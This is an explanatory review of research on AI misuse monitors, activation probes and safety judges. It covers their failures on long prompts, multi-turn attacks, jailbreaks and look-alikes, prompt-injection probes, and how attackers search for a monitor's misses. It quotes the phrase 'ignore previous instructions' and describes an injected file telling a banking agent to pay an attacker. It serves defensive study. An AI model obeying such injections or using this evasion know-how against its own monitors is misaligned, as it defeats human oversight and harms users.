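Results from image classifiers are only indirect evidence of how monitors behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, January 2026) tests how misuse monitors handle such inputs. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They left out long prompts because training on them takes a lot of compute. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

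They tested the probes under nine conditions, four harmless and five harmful:

- **Short prompts** included ordinary coding requests, attacks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks.
- **Long prompts** consisted of a request, harmless or harmful, placed among whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Multi-turn conversations** began innocently and either stayed harmless or gradually turned into attacks.
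- **Existing jailbreaks** were short attacks altered by known methods of getting past safeguards.
- **Adaptive prompts** were attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. They counted only if the model's reply was actually harmful.

The researchers also prompted Gemini models to do the same task as the probes. The labels came from cybersecurity experts or from how the researchers built each prompt, so the results are error rates, not rates of disagreement with a Gemini judge. In the table, the harmless rows give false-positive rates and the harmful rows give false-negative rates, all as percentages.

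| | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, long training | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless: short, ordinary | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Harmless: short, resembling attacks | 11.41 | 10.07 | 7.04 | 6.71 | 14.09 | 25.50 |
| Harmless: multi-turn, resembling attacks | 8.20 | 3.28 | 4.92 | 11.48 | 19.67 | 14.75 |
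| Harmless: long, ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmful: short | 13.69 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.58 | 8.58 | 11.37 |
| Harmful: long | 99.13 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 55.41 |
| Harmful: multi-turn | 63.32 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 26.25 | 13.51 | 27.41 |
| Harmful: existing jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 8.74 | 10.64 |
| Harmful: adaptive prompts | 47.56 | 43.39 | 35.50 | 42.46 | 20.65 | 41.76 |
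| Weighted error | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 2.04 | 3.71 |

The last row combines the nine error rates into a weighted average. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight because those prompts make up almost all traffic. The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising the same kind of average on separate validation data.

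The published averages seem to weight misses by 2 rather than 5, since a weight of 2 reproduces them to within rounding. A weight of 5 would raise the averaged linear probe's error from 6.2% to 12.3%, and the attention probe would fall behind Flash Lite.

A single average hides how much performance varies across inputs. The attention probe misses seven in eight long attacks, yet its published score is better than Flash Lite's. The two perform about equally on short attacks, so a developer who tested only short prompts would not see the failure.

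### How a long prompt hides a short attack

The averaged linear probe gives every token a score and takes the mean. For illustration, suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 4, each token of the surrounding code scores −2, and the probe flags anything with a mean above 0. In a prompt of n tokens, the mean is

(200 × 4 − 2 × (n − 200)) / n = 1,200/n − 2

On its own, the attack scores 4. Once the prompt reaches 600 tokens, the mean score falls to 0 and the probe no longer flags it. At 900,000 tokens, the mean is −1.999, almost the same as for code without an attack.

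An attention probe takes a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations, so it can learn to emphasise suspicious tokens. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of a code token, the average in a 10,000-token prompt is about 2.0, well above the threshold. But at 900,000 tokens, the attack gets only about 2% of the total weight, and the average is −1.9. A probe like this could pass every test on prompts of ordinary length and still miss an attack inside a large codebase.

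The selected probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as its score. In the example, a window that lies inside the attack scores 4 however long the prompt is. This design missed 3.03% of long attacks, although its training included no long prompts.

Taking a maximum has a cost, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless window in a million exceeds the threshold, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of n windows does so is

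1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for a prompt with 1,000 windows and 59% for one with 900,000. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but the problem appeared in the tests. One probe that took maxima over single tokens flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. A linear probe with the running average that Cunningham and colleagues proposed missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of those prompts. Its ten-token average presumably helps, since one odd token can't trigger a flag alone. It also passes the activations through a small neural network before scoring them, which may help it separate attacks from code.

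The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, search about 2,500 probe designs. They tested two of these designs further, and both took maxima. The better one had a weighted error of 2.53%, close to the selected probe's.

Training on long prompts also worked. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the probe's design could detect them given suitable training data. However, training cost 22 times as much. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the researchers had to load them in pieces. A developer who can't afford this can get most of the benefit by changing how the probe combines its token scores.

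Long prompts can defeat language models as well. Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, but Flash Lite missed 55.41%, and neither has a probe's fixed rule for averaging. (The difference between Flash and the selected probe is less certain than it looks. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean 14 misses for Flash and 7 for the probe.)

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found the same weakness in open safety classifiers. They hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 configurations of these classifiers. As the input grew from about 250 words to 32,000, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest fall, from 83.7% to 68.9%. Results were similar with chat logs, code or Chinese text as the filler.

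To test whether length itself was responsible, they filled the input with repeated copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text. Recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 in the matching test with harmless filler, so dilution accounts for most of the loss. In the six models they examined internally, attention to the harmful passage dropped by a factor of three to five.

Chen and colleagues also tried splitting long inputs into short pieces, running the classifier on each piece, and flagging the whole input if any piece was flagged. With the piece size adjusted to the length of the input, this raised the six models' average F1 from 0.65 to 0.82. Splitting requires more computation and, like taking the maximum over windows, creates more chances for harmless text to be flagged.

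If the judge is a language model that misses attacks hidden in long text, a monitor trained on its verdicts will probably learn to miss them too. A developer can guard against this by testing the judge on known attacks hidden in long harmless text before using it to label long conversations.

### Unfamiliar conversations and jailbreaks

The selected probe did worse on attacks spread over several turns. It missed 26.25% of them, about twice as many as Flash. Rarity looks like a more likely cause here, since only 41 of the 1,969 attacks in training, or about 2%, were of this kind. Another possible explanation is that each message may be harmless on its own, and a ten-token window covers only a small part of one message. The activations carry some information from earlier turns, though perhaps not enough. Training the same probe with several hundred more multi-turn attacks would help show which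 explanation is right, but the researchers didn't report such a test.

The jailbreak results are the strongest evidence against treating all unfamiliar inputs alike. The training data contained no existing jailbreaks or adaptive prompts. The selected probe missed 2.41% of existing jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.74%. The probe missed more of the short attacks without a jailbreak (8.58%), perhaps because a jailbreak's alterations themselves look suspicious in the activations. But the probe missed 42.46% of adaptive prompts, compared with 20.65% for Flash. An attack disguised as a story may have less in common with the direct requests in the training data, and an attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until a version gets through.

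*Before the Last Token* (2026) describes a similar contrast in probes that read only the last token of a prompt. These probes missed many more harmful requests when the prompt's structure changed than when only the wording was unfamiliar. Across three models, they caught between 96.2% and 100% of the direct harmful requests in two collections they hadn't trained on. They did much worse when the researchers wrapped harmful requests from another collection in jailbreak templates, although they could catch most of those requests without the templates.

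How much a probe misses depends as much on its type as on the type of prompt. In the Gemini study, the averaged linear probe missed 70.48% of the existing jailbreaks, about 29 times as many as the selected probe, although neither was trained on any of them.

### How much rarity explains

The rarity of attacks in traffic gives developers a reason to set a high threshold, which increases misses even if the training data are perfectly balanced. The Gemini researchers also chose their probes and thresholds with a lower weight on misses. The selected design's false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate rose from 8.6% to 16.7% on short attacks, from 26.3% to 39.4% on multi-turn attacks, and from 42.5% to 69.6% on adaptive prompts.

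The miss rate rose most, in percentage points, for attacks that were already hard for the probe to detect. These attacks have scores near the threshold, and they can include common kinds of attack as well as rare ones.

Rarity in training matters when developers don't correct for it, as the self-harm results show, but giving rare examples extra weight can offset much of the effect. Rarity can't explain why compression and distillation affect balanced classes unevenly, or why, of two probes trained on the same short prompts, one missed 88% of long attacks and the other missed 3%. A developer who wants to predict where a monitor will fail should look first at kinds of input missing from its training data, particularly those with a different length or structure, and at subjects on which the judge itself is unreliable, because how often an input occurs is a much weaker guide.

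## Harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones

Training data can lack some kinds of harmless input as well as some kinds of harmful input. A look-alike is a harmless input that shares surface features with harmful ones. A student who asks how attackers got into a company's network in a past breach uses many of the same words as someone planning a new attack. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants to "kill" a process, meaning stop a program. In the Gemini study, the selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts.

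*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that flagged harmless prompts containing words such as "charge" and "punish". It also flagged prompts that began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, even when the request that followed was innocent.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a monitor learns a cue that accompanied harm in training instead of the harm itself. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected examples from across machine learning. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on a cow on a beach, because it had learned to detect the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scans, and some hospitals had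 more pneumonia patients than others.

Testing on held-out data won't expose a shortcut that also works on that data. Suppose the phrase "ignore previous instructions" appears in 90% of the harmful training examples and 1% of the harmless ones. A monitor that looks only for this phrase will have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on any test set drawn from the same source. If a security company uses it to screen documents, and 20% of the harmless ones quote the phrase, its false-positive rate will rise to 20%.

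Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five filters for this kind of error. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing three words or phrases common in attacks. They attribute differences like this to the trigger words, but the two sets also contained different prompts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a better test. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of them, so the words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point increase. The words mattered more for ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% when they were removed.

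Some recent classifiers rarely flag harmless prompts that contain such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. The rate for IBM's Granite classifier rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, but Llama Guard 3's reached only 0.9%, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts. Several of these classifiers are designed to detect harmful content in general, though, so they are probably less likely than a dedicated injection filter to associate these words with attacks.

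### The prompt-injection probes

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its user or developer. The injection is indirect when the attacker puts the instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies activation probes that screen what an agent reads and send suspicious items to a slower check.

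They used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications, and ran about 23,000 agent tasks on each of six open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. The probe reads the model's activations just before the agent acts. The positive training examples are usually moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. Probes trained this way had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00.

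Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier with no access to the model did almost as well. Its only inputs were seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three giving the lengths of its texts. It scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments, and an injection usually makes the text longer, so a probe can pass the standard test by tracking the agent's position in the conversation and the length of the text it has just read.

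To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers varied the text at the moment of the attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attacked version, the file contains a formatted message, signed in the user's name, that asks the agent to send money to the attacker. They compared this with four alternatives:

- **A clean twin** is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection, so the file contains an ordinary bill.
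- **A harmless look-alike** has the same formatting and signature, but the message says that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- **A harmless instruction** is a plain sentence meant for a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- **A plain-text attack** contains the attacker's request without the formatting.

A good probe should flag only the last of these. The table shows the median percentage that the probes flagged across the six models, at a threshold of 0.5. "Repaired" refers to probes that Kale and Vishwanath trained on additional data.

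| | Familiar applications: standard | Familiar applications: repaired | New applications: standard | New applications: repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attacks | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probes learned to distinguish injections to some extent, with a median AUROC of 0.87, well above chance, when ranking attacks against their clean twins in familiar applications. But they also flagged four in five clean twins, which contain nothing suspicious. The labels come from how the researchers built each case, so these figures measure the probes' accuracy rather than their disagreement with a judge. Still, a judge that read a clean twin would have little reason to flag it, so most of these false alarms would presumably be disagreements too.

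In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a similar problem with a probe for a web agent that reads screenshots. The probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages almost perfectly, but it gave banners of scrambled letters about the same scores as malicious ones. It ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.72. The test had only 20 attacked pages, so these comparisons are imprecise.

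Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. Their paper, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, is the source of Kale and Vishwanath's standard training method. It reports AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight models on attacks, instructions and applications absent from training. Dong and colleagues argue that larger training sets reduce reliance on shortcuts, citing a gap between training and test scores that narrows as the data grows. But this gap can only reveal cues that differ between the two sets. If injections arrive at similar points in the conversation in both sets, a probe that relies on position will score well on both.

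### Training on twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath repaired the probes by changing the training data. For each formatted attack, they added its clean twin and a harmless look-alike as negatives, and the plain-text version as a positive. They also added every other moment from the clean runs. The repaired probes used a slightly different training method from the standard ones, but this explains little of the improvement on look-alikes, because probes trained with the new method on the old data still flagged 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

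Adding twins and adding look-alikes to the training data fixed different problems. With twins alone, the flag rate on twins fell from 57% to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. With look-alikes alone, the rate on look-alikes fell from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of twins. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins, so more harmless data isn't enough unless it matches the attacks in position. The repair carried over only partly to other formats. In familiar applications, the repaired probes flagged 49% of harmless notices placed in two attack formats that had no look-alikes in training, down from 92% before the repair.

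In new applications, the repaired probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. Part of this drop comes from the threshold, because the repaired probes gave lower scores overall. They ranked plain-text attacks above their twins slightly better than the standard probes did.

A stricter threshold also prevents many of the standard probes' false alarms on look-alikes. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1% of normal material in the training applications. In familiar applications, the standard probes then flagged 22% of look-alikes and the repaired ones 2%. The repaired probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probes and 91% for the new training method alone. In new applications, with the threshold set on each application's own traffic, the standard probes caught 87%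 and the repaired ones 74%. The repair therefore clearly reduces false alarms, but whether it improves recall depends on the application and the threshold.

The same data also helped a simple word-counting classifier that did not use the activations, cutting its flag rate on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to general safety classifiers, with about 156,000 harmless prompts that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary of harmful ones but change the purpose.

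### Classifiers that ignore the stated rule

A fine-tuned language model can learn the wrong rule even when the right one is in the prompt. Martin and Roger describe two such failures. In "overflowing", the model flags more than the rule covers. Their classifier, trained to detect whether a conversation involved a cyberattack, also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. In "sticking", the model keeps applying the old rule after the prompt changes, as their classifier did when asked whether the user was French.

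Both failures make sense given the training data. The harmless examples were mostly defensive or educational questions about security, so "flag anything harmful" would fit the labels about as well as "flag cyberattacks". The question the model had to answer was always the same, so the model could fit the labels without using it. A request for a chemical weapon is harmful, but flagging it under a rule about cyberattacks is still a false positive, which may send the case to the wrong specialist or add a cyberattack to a user's record.

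The tendency to learn a broad rule can also be useful. Martin and Roger tested the cyber classifier on a different task, spotting AI agents that take dangerous actions nobody requested. It achieved 75% of the improvement from training directly on that task. Adding cyber examples also helped when some examples of the target task were available, even when the cyber examples outnumbered them 14 to one. Sticking didn't appear in this test, probably because the agents' transcripts looked so different from the cyber conversations.

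The further training on general instructions that mostly fixed sticking also mostly fixed overflowing, and it only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Mixing the instruction examples with the classification examples diluted the classification training, but doing the classification first preserved most of its benefit. The dilution occurs because each classification example trains the model on a single token, the verdict, while the instruction examples averaged about 4,000 tokens. In one experiment, the training data contained 3,000 verdicts and about 800 million tokens of other text. Most of these experiments used Qwen3 models, so other models may overflow or stick to a different extent.

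### What false positives cost

A monitor that flags harmless look-alikes may still catch every harmful case, but if it blocks what it flags, it also turns away users with legitimate questions. Students, journalists and security staff who regularly ask about sensitive subjects will be refused most often. Some systems can reduce this problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a coding agent. When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

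If flags go to a reviewer instead, the reviewer has to check every one. At a threshold of 0.5, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes would flag about 315,000 of every million items in familiar applications, compared with 74,000 for the repaired probes. At one second per check, reviewing those flags would take about 88 hours for the standard probes and 21 hours for the repaired ones.

People also pay less attention when nearly everything they review is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at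 risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative, so the figures may understate how careful people are in their own work. The decline still suggests that people reviewing a long queue of false alarms may become less likely to catch a harmful action.

Developers can raise the threshold to shorten the queue, but then the monitor misses more harmful cases. Suppose look-alikes make up 2% of harmless traffic, and the monitor flags 30% of them and 0.1% of everything else. Its false-positive rate is

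0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%, and look-alikes cause about 86% of the false alarms. If the developer can afford a rate of only 0.1%, the threshold has to rise until the monitor flags fewer than 5% of look-alikes. Since the monitor gives look-alikes and real attacks similar scores, many real attacks will fall below the new threshold as well.

Anthropic's coding monitor shows the same trade-off, although its reduction in false alarms came from adding a second, slower check. The first filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second check, the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Both of these miss rates come from only 52 real incidents, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

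### Judges that over-flag

Expensive judges also mistake harmless inputs for harmful ones. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested whether 20 language models could find unsafe exchanges in conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each classified 83% of the conversations correctly, but most of the models tended to flag harmless conversations as unsafe. The problem may be milder in ordinary traffic, because the set included only conversations that at least four of six smaller models had flagged, so the harmless ones all resembled unsafe ones. The person who labelled the conversations revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which probably made the models look more accurate than they were.

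In the Gemini study, too, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about twice as many of the short, harmless security questions as the selected probe did. Replacing a cheap monitor with a frontier model may not reduce false alarms on harmless look-alikes. A monitor trained on an over-cautious judge's verdicts will also tend to be over-cautious.

The position shortcut is different because it comes from how the researchers assembled the probe's training data, so there is no reason to expect it in a judge that reads the text. Developers can use clean twins to expose this kind of error without relying on a judge's opinion, because they already know the twins contain no injection. For look-alikes that depend on a user's purpose, someone still has to decide what counts as harmless. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels in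 the test sets.

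## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A test set measures how often a monitor errs on inputs that someone collected in advance. An attacker whose request gets blocked can change it and try again, and needs only one version to get through. The monitor's security then depends on how long it takes to find an error, and an average over random cases is a poor measure of that.

### How many tries an attacker needs

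Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful inputs. If every try has the same independent chance p of getting past it, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent tries has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it, and 69 tries give an even chance. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 300 tries to 26%, but 3,000 tries bring it back to 95%.

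The same arithmetic shows why a perfect test score is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful inputs still has a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a random test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem for language models in general. Developers test them on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send billions a day.

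The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, some of which help the attacker and some the defender. Most monitors give similar verdicts on similar inputs, so 300 small variations on one request may amount to only a few independent tries. The chance of success also depends on the subject. Suppose the 1% average comes from a miss rate of 10% on a tenth of all subjects and zero on the rest. An attacker who needs help with one particular subject then has only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding, however many times they try. An attacker who will accept any subject, and knows which ones the monitor handles badly, needs about 30 tries for a 95% chance.

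Attackers also learn from each verdict, so their later tries are better, and they can share an input that works. But the monitor flags each failed try, which at a miss rate of 1% means 99 flags, on average, before the first success. A developer who suspends accounts after a few flags can make the search much slower, unless the attacker has a copy of the monitor to practise on.

Jones and colleagues have a method that allows for differences between queries. They gave each query its own probability pᵢ of drawing a harmful answer from the model, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

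1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries most likely to produce harmful output. Jones and colleagues fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating the risk from the riskiest of n new queries. A developer could probably adapt these methods to a monitor's scores, using the lowest-scoring harmful inputs in a test to estimate how often others would fall below the threshold. However, both methods assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and the simulated attackers in the Jones study didn't adapt. The forecasts therefore work better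 for many people who each try once than for one person who keeps trying.

### The judge's miss rate

Attackers can search for a judge's errors too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as to a response's style, raised the false-negative rate of common safety judges by up to 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judges made some of them rate every harmful response as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports low AUROC scores for judges across different attacks, and suggests that attacks may produce distorted text unlike the responses the judges were trained on.

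The loss from replacing a judge with a cheap monitor therefore depends on both miss rates. If the monitor misses 1% of an attacker's tries and the judge misses 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many tries on average to get past the judge, which matters much more if each failed try gets an account banned than if the attacker can keep trying without penalty. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 42% of adaptive prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. An attacker picking from those prompts at random would need about 2.4 tries on average to get past the probe and 4.8 to get past Flash, so neither would stop the attacker for long.

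Developers can measure resistance to search more directly by having experts attack the system and recording how much effort it takes to succeed. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this testing involved 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*.

### Optimising against a copy

Chatbot training provides the best measurements of what happens when someone optimises against a cheap copy of an expensive scorer. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can push a chatbot towards higher scores before its responses get worse. Human verdicts were too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with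 6 billion parameters.

The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained copies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's responses for a copy's score, using one of two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one the copy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model to produce responses that the copy scores higher. With both methods, the gold score rose at first but fell after enough optimisation, while the copy's score kept rising.

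They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

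Here α governs the early gains and β governs how strongly further optimisation pulls the gold score down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or the best of about 150 responses. The gold score would fall back to its starting value at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation, because it makes the initial slope infinite.

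Random errors in the copy wouldn't explain the fall. If the copy's score were the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, each extra point on the copy would bring an average gold gain of

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances this is still a gain, but only of half a point. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike any in the copy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the copy may give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

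β fell roughly with the logarithm of the copy's size, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger copies. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, copies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the model being optimised mattered much less. The gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

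### Later work and the comparison with monitors

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to test how much extra comparisons help. The gold scorer had 70 billion parameters and the copies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The paper varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each copy. The paper's theory predicts that the gain in gold score grows only as √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

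The experiments clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest copy, though, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. The growth was still slow when noise changed about a third of the labels. The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't show how much a developer could gain by labelling inputs that had already fooled the copy.

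A monitor is also a cheap approximation of an expensive scorer. An attacker who writes many versions of a harmful request and keeps the one with the lowest monitor score is using a form of best-of-n selection, so the monitor should be wrong more often on these inputs than on random ones. Larger monitors and more labels should help, but with diminishing returns from labels drawn in the same way as before. Small models may be especially vulnerable if they rely on simple cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied training methods that don't use a separate reward model, found that smaller models relied more heavily on features such as length.

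The numbers don't apply directly to monitors. In these experiments the gold score fell as a side effect, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for harmful inputs that the monitor scores as safe. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. Attackers often have less information than a training process, though, because they may see only whether a request went through, not its score. The experiments also defined the gold scorer as correct, so they leave out the judge's errors.

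### Specialised filters and prompted frontier models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised filters with six general language models, which they asked only to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some disguises change the form of the text, some put the request in a fictional setting, and some come from a language model that refines the request.

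The overall score gives a quarter of its weight to detecting disguised harmful prompts, a quarter to detecting direct harmful prompts, and half to avoiding false positives on direct benign prompts. A filter that flags every prompt or none therefore scores 0.5. The other figures in the table are percentages.

| | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
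|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **General models** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 7.2 | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6 | 78.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.7 | 11.5 | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 0.7 | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4 | 87.0 | 10.6 | 0.825 |
| **Specialised filters** | | | | |
| NeMo | 79.5 | 86.2 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8 | 66.5 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
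| LLM Guard | 79.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9 | 23.6 | 6.3 | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

(The published table has the headings of the two detection columns the other way round, but its separate results for each type of harm match the order here.)

Every general model scored higher than every filter, but much of the gap comes from direct requests. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are designed to detect jailbreaks, missed nearly all the direct harmful requests. Three of the filters caught more disguised requests than DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large did. NeMo, the best filter, is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more detailed prompt.

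One commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' blog post about the benchmark, thought the benign prompts were too easy to reveal whether general models flag too much. The published examples include a question about whether the model prefers going to the cinema or watching films at home. The score also leaves out borderline prompts and harmless requests in disguise, which are the inputs most likely to cause false alarms. Even on these easy prompts, GPT-4's false-positive rate was 1.5%, which is 15 times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. With only 330 benign prompts, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.3%, which is above that limit.

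Another objection was that a developer needs to know how many seriously harmful requests a monitor catches at a very low false-positive rate on real traffic, counting only requests that the guarded model would answer. BELLS doesn't measure this. Commenters also brought up the cost of running a frontier model on every query. The researchers replied that a smaller model from the same family might add only about 10% to costs, but they hadn't tested this. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it provided the benchmark's initial labels.

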